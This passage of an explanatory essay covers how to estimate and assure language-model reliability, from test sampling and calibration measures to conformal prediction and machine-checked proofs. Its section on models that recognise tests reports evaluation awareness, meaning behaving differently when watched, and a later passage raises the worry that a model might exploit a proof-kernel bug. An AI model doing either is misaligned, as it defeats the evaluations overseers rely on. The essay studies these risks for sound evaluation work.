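Testers also have to draw their inputs from the operational profile. Suppose the test ledgers never include payments in foreign currency, and 2% of the ledgers that firms actually submit do. After 4,600 clean trials, the testers can claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for the other 98%. For the foreign-currency ledgers they have no evidence at all, so the overall error rate could be as high as

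0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.021

or about 1 in 48. More trials of the same sort would barely change this, whereas a few hundred ledgers with foreign payments would change it a great deal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, warns in a passage added on 9 September that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Taking test inputs from real use can help narrow the gap between testing and deployment. OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with its staff's requests to Codex, its coding agent. How well this simulation matches wider use is limited by how similar those requests are to other people's.

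### Systems that change during testing

Daniels and Tudor insist that testing must start over after any change to a program, including a repair, unless someone can show why the earlier results still apply. A program that ran for 10,000 hours without an error has a better record than one that made ten errors in that time, even if its programmers have fixed all ten faults, because the second program probably has more faults left.

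Language models can change considerably within a single round of testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Early testing is meant to find such problems, but a refusal rate measured in October would have been almost the opposite of one measured in November.

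GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a grading effort that took two and a half years would be out of date long before it ended. Results from earlier versions provide some evidence about a new one. If five versions in a row have met a target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for someone with no prior opinion gives the sixth a 6 in 7 chance of meeting it. The formula treats the versions as independent attempts of the same kind, but Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and the same is true of language models.

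### Models that recognise tests

The calculation is also valid only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A spreadsheet formula does so automatically. Other conventional programs can be made to behave differently. Daniels and Tudor, for example, mention malicious code that stays inactive, possibly for years, until certain conditions arise. A language model can behave differently without anyone writing such code, because tests often have recognisable features, such as an implausible story or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave, and the model can respond to these as it does to anything else in its input.

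Models sometimes show signs of recognising that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested and sometimes told the researchers so. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without writing this down.

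Suppose, pessimistically, that a model never errs when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41.1% of 4,600 trials, only the other 2,700 or so are evidence about ordinary use. A result with no errors then supports an error rate below 1 in 590 instead of 1 in 1,000, which is a modest loss. This calculation assumes that testers can tell how many tests the model recognised, and that the remaining tests are otherwise typical. If the model recognised every test without showing it, a result with no errors would be no evidence about ordinary use.

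Recognising a test doesn't always change the result. If a model misreads a refund posted twice because it handles such entries badly, recognising the test may not help it much. The concern is greater for behaviour that a model can get right but doesn't always, such as staying within its permissions. GPT-6 Astra's 0% result was for behaviour of this kind, and OpenAI's system card advises readers to read such results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

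### Programs that may have no faults

For some programs, a clean record can support a stronger conclusion than that the error rate is low. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) call a program "perfect" if it will never err, however long people use it. The *probability of perfection* is the probability that a program is perfect. Any particular program is either perfect or not, so this probability usually expresses an observer's uncertainty. It can also describe a process for making programs, as the proportion of perfect programs among all those the process might have produced.

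Claiming that a system is completely correct may sound more ambitious than claiming an error rate of one in a billion, but it can be easier to believe. Bishop and colleagues compare two engineers. One thinks a system is so simple that its designers may have got it completely right. The other thinks a system is too complex to be correct, yet is confident that it will hardly ever fail. The system's simplicity and careful analysis, including a formal proof if one exists, can support the first engineer's opinion. It is much less clear what could support the second's.

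To be 99% sure of no errors in 100 uses, an engineer has to show an error rate below about 1 in 10,000. For 10,000 uses, the rate has to be below about 1 in a million. But an engineer who is 99% sure that a program is perfect is at least 99% sure that it will make no errors, however many times it is used.

Suppose the bookkeeper thinks there is an even chance that her corrected formula is perfect, and that otherwise it errs once in 1,000 months. A perfect formula is certain to pass 4,600 trials, and a faulty one passes with probability 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.01. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of perfection after 4,600 clean trials is

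0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

She can then be 99% sure that the formula will be right in all of the next 4,600 trials, or the next million. Someone who began with no opinion about the error rate would give even odds that it will be right in all of the next 4,600.

This confidence depends largely on assuming that a faulty formula would err as often as once in 1,000 trials. A formula that errs once in 100,000 trials has a 95.5% chance of passing the same test, so passing raises the probability of perfection only from 0.50 to 0.51. Adams found at IBM that such small faults are common in large programs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that engineers usually can't show that a fault would cause errors at some minimum rate, because it is hard to prove by experiment that a very rare event is impossible.

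They therefore assume that a faulty program has whichever error rate gives the most pessimistic prediction. Suppose a car maker initially gives some software a 50% chance of being fault-free, and its fleet then runs for a year without an error. Even under this assumption, the chance of another year without an error is above 80%. This guaranteed minimum falls for longer periods, but never below the original 50%.

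### Could a language model be perfect?

One error is enough to show that a system is not perfect, and language models have made many on open-ended tasks like the bookkeeper's summaries.

When a model chooses its tokens at random, a wrong token always has some chance of being selected unless the program excludes unlikely tokens, because the formula for a token's probability contains exp(zᵢ/T), which is never zero. Strictly speaking, e(x) is then above zero for every input. With temperature zero and repeatable arithmetic, the choice is no longer random, so e(x) can be zero.

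A language model might still make no errors on a narrow task. For example, a deterministic model might correctly add any two whole numbers below 100 when the request is always worded the same way. There are only 10,000 such requests, so testers could try them all. Bishop and colleagues mention exhaustive testing like this as a rare case in which testers can be certain of the error rate. But hardly anyone needs a language model for these sums, and the result wouldn't cover requests worded differently.

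For tasks between these extremes, testing can overcome a sceptical prior, but rarer errors take more trials to rule out. If the prior probability of perfection is only 1% and the alternative is an error rate of 1 in 1,000, then 4,600 clean trials raise the probability to 50% and another 4,600 raise it to 99%. If the alternative is one error in 100,000, going from 1% to 99% takes 920,000 clean trials, all of which someone has to grade. Rare errors on unusual inputs are also what one would expect from a model that has learned from examples.

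The prior is also harder to justify for a language model than for a formula. The bookkeeper can read her formula and see that it covers every row, but nobody can tell from a model's billions of numbers whether it handles every ledger. No earlier language model is known to have been free of errors on a task as varied as hers. A more plausible hypothesis is what Strigini and Povyakalo call "quasi-fault-freeness", an error rate too close to zero to matter in practice over a system's life. They suggest that long, clean records from similar earlier products could support this hypothesis, but companies replace language models too quickly to build up many records that long.

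A small program used alongside a language model could still be perfect. Zhao and colleagues describe safety systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. If one channel is complex and the other is simple and possibly perfect, the chance that both fail is at most the complex channel's error rate multiplied by the chance that the simple one is imperfect. This bound requires the complex channel's failure and the simple channel's imperfection to be independent once those probabilities are known. It holds even if an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.

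The bookkeeper could apply this to a single figure, the cash left at the end of the month. Suppose the model gets it wrong in 1 summary in 100, and a short program recalculates it from the ledger and blocks the summary if the two figures differ. If there is a 10% chance that the program has a fault, a wrong cash figure gets through at most once in 1,000 summaries. She would need far fewer than 4,600 graded summaries to support this claim, because 460 without an error are enough to support the model's error rate of 1 in 100. But the program checks only the cash figure, so it would let through a summary that named the wrong customer as paying late.

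## Whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A program that rechecks the cash figure doesn't check the rest of the bookkeeper's summary. Suppose graders have found that 95% of the model's figures on accounts like hers are right. She then knows the average of the per-input error probability, e(x), but not its value for any particular figure. If each figure came with a confidence score, she might be able to check only those with low scores.

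### Two models that are right equally often

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 950 right. Model A assigns 95% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 99.5% to 900 of its answers and 54.5% to the other 100. On average, 895.5 of B's confident answers and 54.5 of its doubtful ones are right, for the same total of 950.

Both models are perfectly calibrated. For every confidence level c,

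share of answers right, among those given confidence c = c

Kalai and colleagues trace this standard to the statistician Philip Dawid, who applied it to weather forecasts in 1982. (The calibration in their lower bound on errors is a weaker property, and concerns the probabilities of whole texts.)

With model B, a user can accept 900 answers at an error rate of 0.5% and check the other 100. If the checks catch every error, about 4.5 wrong answers remain among the 1,000. Model A's confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check, so a user who checks 100 of them at random will catch about 5 errors and miss 45.

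B is better at discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Three measures of discrimination are common, and Rabanser and colleagues' predictability scores for agents draw on the same ideas.

*Expected calibration error* measures calibration alone. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

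expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Discrimination is usually measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

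The *Brier score* combines the two. If cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower values are better. The table also includes Model C, which gives the same answers as Model B but assigns 80% confidence to the 900 right answers and 20% to the 100 wrong ones.

| | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
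|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.93 | 0.029 |
| Model C | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.075 |

C has the worst Brier score, yet it is more useful than A. Anyone with enough graded answers could find out that C's "80%" answers are right 99.5% of the time and its "20%" answers 54.5% of the time, and relabel them. Statisticians call this recalibration, and Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, warns that it can take a lot of data. Relabelling can't separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because all its answers have the same label.

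A model that scores well on these measures still needs the testing described in the previous section. A label of "99.99%" implies an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and supporting that takes about 30,000 trials without an error among answers with that label. If those answers were right only 99.9% of the time, they would be wrong ten times as often as claimed, but expected calibration error would barely reflect this because the gap between stated and actual accuracy would be only 0.0009.

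B's 99.5% is also an average over 900 answers. B would still be calibrated if nine of those answers each had an even chance of being wrong and the other 891 were certain to be right. Good discrimination only replaces one broad average with several narrower ones, so the bookkeeper's figure could still be one of the nine.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The most direct source of a confidence score is the probability that the model gave to each token in its answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, but longer answers then score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a five-token answer gets 0.90 and a twenty-token answer gets 0.67. Dobriban describes a correction that takes the nth root for an answer of n tokens, which brings both back to 0.98. A harder problem is that a model can word the same answer in many ways. "15 pages" and "fifteen pages"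 split the probability between them, so each has a lower probability than the claim they both express.

Neither problem arises on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on such questions. The model's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the outputs they prefer. These results are old and cover one model, and users of commercial services often can't see the probabilities.

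#### Stated confidence

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested whether a model's stated confidence is informative. Lee showed each of six models three short answers to an exam question about happiness, written by students aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and give a confidence from 0 to 100. The test was deliberately difficult, since the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer and the 45-year-old had written about hockey tickets.

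When Lee gave no information about where the texts came from, the results were:

| Model | Matches right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Across the four versions of the matching task, the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was −0.015, indistinguishable from zero. That makes it close to a real example of Model A. The correlation was weakly positive for Claude Fable 5, at 0.12, and negative for Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, falling as low as −0.27. Someone who checked only the low-confidence matches from those three would have been checking the ones more likely to be correct.

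Three texts on one topic can't show how often stated confidence misleads in general, and Lee doesn't claim that they do. Lee also calculates the correlations as if the three matches in each session were independent, although one wrong match makes at least one other wrong. The study shows that an average confidence close to the average accuracy is poor evidence that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even for a mid-2026 model.

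#### Agreement across samples

A user can instead run the same question several times and see whether the answers match. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple version on 4,326 factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined to answer. The shares of right and wrong answers follow from the published scores:

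| Model | Right, without and with the filter | Wrong, without and with the filter | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 28%, 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 47%, 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 49%, 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 45%, 37% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter removed two-thirds of the wrong answers and only a seventh of the right ones, so agreement did help separate them. The questions are obscure (one asks which years a particular Mexican served as vice president), and newer models have replaced all four, so the error rates matter less than how much the filter changed them. But every model still gave many wrong answers after the filter. Most of these were wrong answers that the model gave twice, the kind of error that Tan and colleagues found hardest to detect in larger models.

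When a model answers the same question more than once, the share of answers that agree can serve as its confidence. Dobriban describes a method in which another language model first groups the answers by meaning, so that "15 pages" and "fifteen pages" count as one answer. The method requires several runs per question.

#### Probes

A *probe* is a small program that uses the numbers inside a model as it answers to predict whether the answer will be right. Developers train it on answers they have already graded. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries information about accuracy. A probe could in principle detect uncertainty that the text doesn't show, and it doesn't require running the model repeatedly. But building one requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial chatbots don't have. Like any other confidence score, a probe's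 predictions also need testing on answers it wasn't trained on.

### Scoring that makes guessing costly

A model that sometimes replies "I don't know" expresses two levels of confidence. Most tests discourage that reply because it earns no points, while a guess might. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave a little.

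They propose telling the model, in the question, that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, the condition becomes

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

p − pt > t − pt

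p > t

A model gets the best score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Most tests now have no penalty, which corresponds to a threshold of zero. Giving t points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. The proposal is new in stating the penalty in the question, and in doing so in the main tests that companies compete on rather than in special tests for false statements. If the penalty is hidden, guessing at 60% confidence would be right under one scoring rule and wrong under another.

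Kalai and colleagues tested the same four models with stated confidence thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four still scored below zero without the agreement filter, so they would have done better by never answering. At the 75% threshold, where a wrong answer loses three points, a score below zero means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong. Answering was worthwhile only with at least a 75% chance of being right, so the models were overconfident. The filter, which had lowered accuracy on the ordinary test, raised their scores at every stated threshold.

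A model can score well on error rate yet decline to answer too often to be useful. InfoQ (2025) reported that OpenAI had reduced the error rate from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. A commenter worked out that more than half of the newer model's responses would be "I don't know" and added, "Nobody would use something that did that". This seems too strong for a bookkeeper, who would rather have a blank than an invented customer, but the complaint would be fair if the model left most of her summary blank.

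The right threshold also depends on the use, which Kalai and colleagues illustrate by contrasting a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up weight limit for a lift. They concede that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so a model that responds well to stated penalties may still guess too much without them. Their scheme also doesn't allow for hedged answers such as "probably fuel, but check", which might be the most useful kind in a summary.

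### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test that penalises wrong answers in this way. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. One question asks for the energy content of a ton of coke made from coal, to one decimal place. Models answer from memory, without searching the web, and are told to answer only if confident. Another model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

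The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The test also has a second measure, which its makers call the "hallucination rate" and which is easier to understand as a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The guessing rate covers only the questions that the model did not get fully right. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partly right one. The error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that got 999 of 1,000 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a guessing rate of 100% and an error rate of 0.1%.

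The testing company Artificial Analysis revised its AA-Omniscience test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. The lowest guessing rates on the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The company reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

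For two of these models, the net score makes it possible to work out the error rate. If c is the share of questions answered correctly and i the share answered wrongly, Gemini 4 Carbon's results mean that c − i = 0.54 and i = 0.11(1 − c). Solving these equations, and the equivalent ones for Claude Opus 5.5, gives approximately:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing rate | 11% | 50% |
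| Net score | 54 | 48 |
| Right, of all questions | 59% | 65% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 5% | 17% |
| Wrong, of all right and wrong answers | 7% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Claude suits a user who wants a best guess on every question, and Gemini suits one who will act on the answers without checking them. Neither error rate predicts how often the model would make mistakes in the bookkeeper's summary, because the questions were chosen to be hard and her figures are in the ledger. The results bear more narrowly on how willing a model is to leave a gap when it lacks a fact.

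Developers can substantially change a model's guessing rate between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The share of right answers didn't fall, so the improvement must have come from replacing wrong answers with refusals or partly right answers.

However, a low guessing rate doesn't prove good discrimination, because a model that refuses nearly everything will also have one. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models that each described 38.8% of a set of people, places and other subjects correctly. Llama-3.1-8B got 30% wrong and declined the rest. Gemma-2-9B, which hardly ever declined, got 59% wrong. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which *KGHaluBench* describes as too many to be useful. To measure discrimination properly, testers would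 also have to find out how many of the declined questions a model would have got right.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns any confidence score, even a poorly calibrated one, into a guarantee about an error rate. Suppose the bookkeeper's model assigns each invoice to one of twelve expense accounts and gives a probability for every account. She wants a shortlist of accounts that includes the right one at least 95% of the time.

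1. She collects 99 past invoices whose right account she knows and which played no part in training the model.
2. For each one she calculates a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right account. A high score means that the model thought the right account unlikely.
3. She sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as her threshold.
4. For a new invoice, she calculates the same score for all twelve accounts and lists every account at or below the threshold.

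The guarantee assumes that the new invoice comes from the same source as the others. The score of its right account is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The shortlist leaves out the right account only if its score is above the threshold, in one of the top five places, which happens at most 5% of the time. In general, for n past cases and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

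The method assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the 100 invoices were equally likely to arrive in any order. Dobriban uses the same reasoning to limit how many requests a model refuses. The method also applies to whole texts. In one version, a language model deletes claims from an answer step by step, and graded examples show how much it must delete for the remaining text to have no false claims at least 95% of the time. Another language model usually judges whether a claim is false, so its mistakes weaken the guarantee. Dobriban notes that most such methods are still in research and not in products.

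This guarantee is called *coverage*, and it is an average in two ways. It averages over different sets of 99 past invoices, so the set she collected might give her 92% or 97%. It also averages over new invoices, so the chance that the shortlist for the invoice on her desk is right may be above or below 95%, depending on how hard that invoice is. Shortlists with only one account could be wrong more than 5% of the time, as long as the others are wrong less often.

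Nor does it hold for each kind of invoice. Suppose 90% of the firm's invoices are domestic and 10% are foreign, and the shortlists include the right account for 99% of the domestic ones but only 59% of the foreign ones:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95

The method's guarantee holds, even though the shortlist omits the right account for two in five foreign invoices. She can fix this by setting a separate threshold for foreign invoices, if she has enough of them and thinks to treat them separately, but she can't do this for every distinction that might matter.

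Conformal prediction doesn't improve discrimination either. If the model's probabilities were random numbers, the shortlists would still include the right account 95% of the time, but they would have to contain about eleven of the twelve accounts. She can at least tell from a long shortlist that the model is of little help with that invoice.

### When the inputs change

A model can stay calibrated when its inputs change. If the firm's accounts get harder, and Model B gives its 54.5% label to 500 answers out of 1,000 instead of 100, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 23%. Answers with each label are still right as often as before, but the bookkeeper has more of them to check.

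The trouble comes when the accuracy behind a label changes. Suppose the firm starts trading abroad, and 45 of B's 900 confident answers now concern foreign payments, of which only 60% are right. The other 855 are as good as before. Among the confident answers there would be, on average,

855 × 0.005 + 45 × 0.4 = 22.3 errors

which is an error rate of 2.5%, five times what the label promises. Nothing in the confidence figures would reveal the change. She would find it only by checking some of the answers that she had planned to accept.

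In Lee's experiment, Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the texts correctly when they came with no description, and 69% when a single line said they came from a community-college biology final. Describing them as a written survey made no difference. The model's stated confidence averaged 68% across all versions of the task, with a standard deviation of 7 points. It was far too cautious when the exam wasn't mentioned. If its confidence stayed near that average in the exam version, it was about right there, and a tester who had used only that version would have called the model well calibrated.

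Conformal prediction fails in the same circumstances, because invoices from before and after a change aren't exchangeable. If foreign invoices grow from a tenth of the total to half, and the shortlists do as well on each kind as before, coverage falls to

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.79

A new version of the model can have a similar effect even if the invoices stay the same, because the old threshold was based on the old model's probabilities. The bookkeeper would have to grade another 99 invoices after each update to restore the guarantee. Grading 99 invoices takes her a morning because she can look up the right account, but grading 99 of her monthly summaries would take about 99 hours.

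## Checking outputs by proof, test or a second opinion

Checking a summary takes the bookkeeper an hour, so she would rather hand the job over, perhaps to a program, a second language model or a colleague. If she then relies on every summary that passes, she needs to trust the checker rather than the model that wrote the summaries.

How much she gains depends on three numbers. Let w be the share of outputs that are wrong, m the share of wrong outputs that the checker misses, and r the share of right outputs that it rejects. Among the outputs it accepts,

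share wrong = w·m / (w·m + (1 − w)(1 − r))

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. A checker that misses 10% of the errors and rejects 2% of the correct outputs accepts 5 wrong outputs and 931 correct ones, so about 0.5% of what it accepts is wrong. If the checker instead misses 60% of the errors, because it tends to make the same mistakes as the model, it accepts 30 wrong outputs, and about 3% of what it accepts is wrong.

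| Outputs wrong before checking | Errors the checker misses | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A model that is wrong half the time is safer to use with a strict enough checker than a much better model is with a lax checker, though more of its attempts are rejected.

The formula assumes one attempt per output, but programs often send a rejected output back to the model for another try. Suppose the model can't get a particular figure right, and the checker has a 10% chance of missing the error in each new attempt. After ten attempts, the chance that the checker has accepted a wrong figure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Unlimited retries are safe only with a checker that practically never misses an error.

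### Machine-checked proof

The strictest checkers are programs that check formal proofs. Every step in a formal proof has to be justified by the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). There are so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software such as Lean or Rocq.

Someone first states a theorem in the software's language. A person or a language model then writes steps meant to prove it. A small part of the software, the *kernel*, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed list of rules. For example, if the proof contains "A" and "if A then B", the kernel accepts "B". A theorem about a program typically has the form "for every input x, the program's output on x meets the specification".

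The kernel checks the steps of a proof the same way regardless of who wrote them or how. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model hallucinates nonsense, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take years of expert effort. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. The team turned each test into a theorem that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal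 check. Fuzz testing could not establish this for every input, because there are about 10²⁴¹ possible files of 100 bytes alone.

Claude's work on the no-crash proofs took a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed.

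The usual comparison is with seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. But the seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires, while Claude's proofs show only that programs don't crash, so a library that returned 5 for 2 + 2 could pass.

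Proof checking in Lean depends on its kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that people had found very few serious bugs in the kernel until 2026, when AI models got very good at finding them. Some users began to worry that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving its theorem. Breitner has not seen a model do this without being asked.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, provided set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked it. De Moura (2026) concedes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a compiler bug could still make con-leche go wrong. The developers therefore wrote a second version in another programming language, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug.

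This arrangement soon had a demanding test when, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and within about a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. People needed to read only the short formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly, and several kernels accepted the proof. One kernel took 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Nobody yet understood how the proof worked, as Madhavapeddy (2026) remarked two days later in *Was software just always too complex for humans?*

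### What a proof leaves out

If the bookkeeper's specification is "the total equals the sum of rows 2 to 40", her faulty formula meets it, and a proof checker's kernel would accept the proof. The total is still wrong in a month with 42 entries, because the specification has the same mistake as the formula. Ariane 5's inertial reference system also did what its specification required when it shut down.

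A proof can also be correct but prove something other than the paper's main theorem. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that in about 38 of these, or about one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the main theorem had been checked would have been wrong about those papers.

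kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows where errors can remain in software. Ten AI agents had written a file compression program, lean-zip, and proved that compressing any data under 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The blogger had a Claude agent attack the program with 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code. But it found one in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, and a crash in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything.

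The result for the proved code was impressive, but the theorem about getting the original back would also hold for a "compressor" that copied the file without shrinking it, so it needs other theorems beside it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program they have verified. Google DeepMind's announcement about the messaging app Signal, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), shows why. It describes a proof of Signal's core cryptographic protections, down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) specifies that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's library.

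*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as models make proofs easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that people still need help with it, but the paper's examples support the argument.

### Older objections to verifying programs

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticized the idea of proving programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result. Nobody will do this for a proof about a program, they said, because it is too long and dull. A programmer who gets back thousands of unreadable lines and the message "verified" therefore has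 little reason to be convinced.

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, returns to the paper by De Millo and his co-authors at a time when engineers are excited about verification, mainly because AI agents write programs that people don't understand and also make proofs easier to produce. The obvious reply to the paper is that a kernel can check a proof so that people don't have to read it. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within days, though it is far longer and less readable than anything De Millo and his co-authors had in mind. There was still a social process, in which dozens of people compiled the code and experts had scrutinised the statement and built competing kernels, but they didn't have to follow the argument.

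The objection is harder to answer for specifications, because a kernel can't check whether a specification is the right one. Keles points out that verified systems such as seL4 earned their reputation partly through peer review and years of use by other researchers, and that people still found bugs in them. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, but the number of reviewers has not grown to match.

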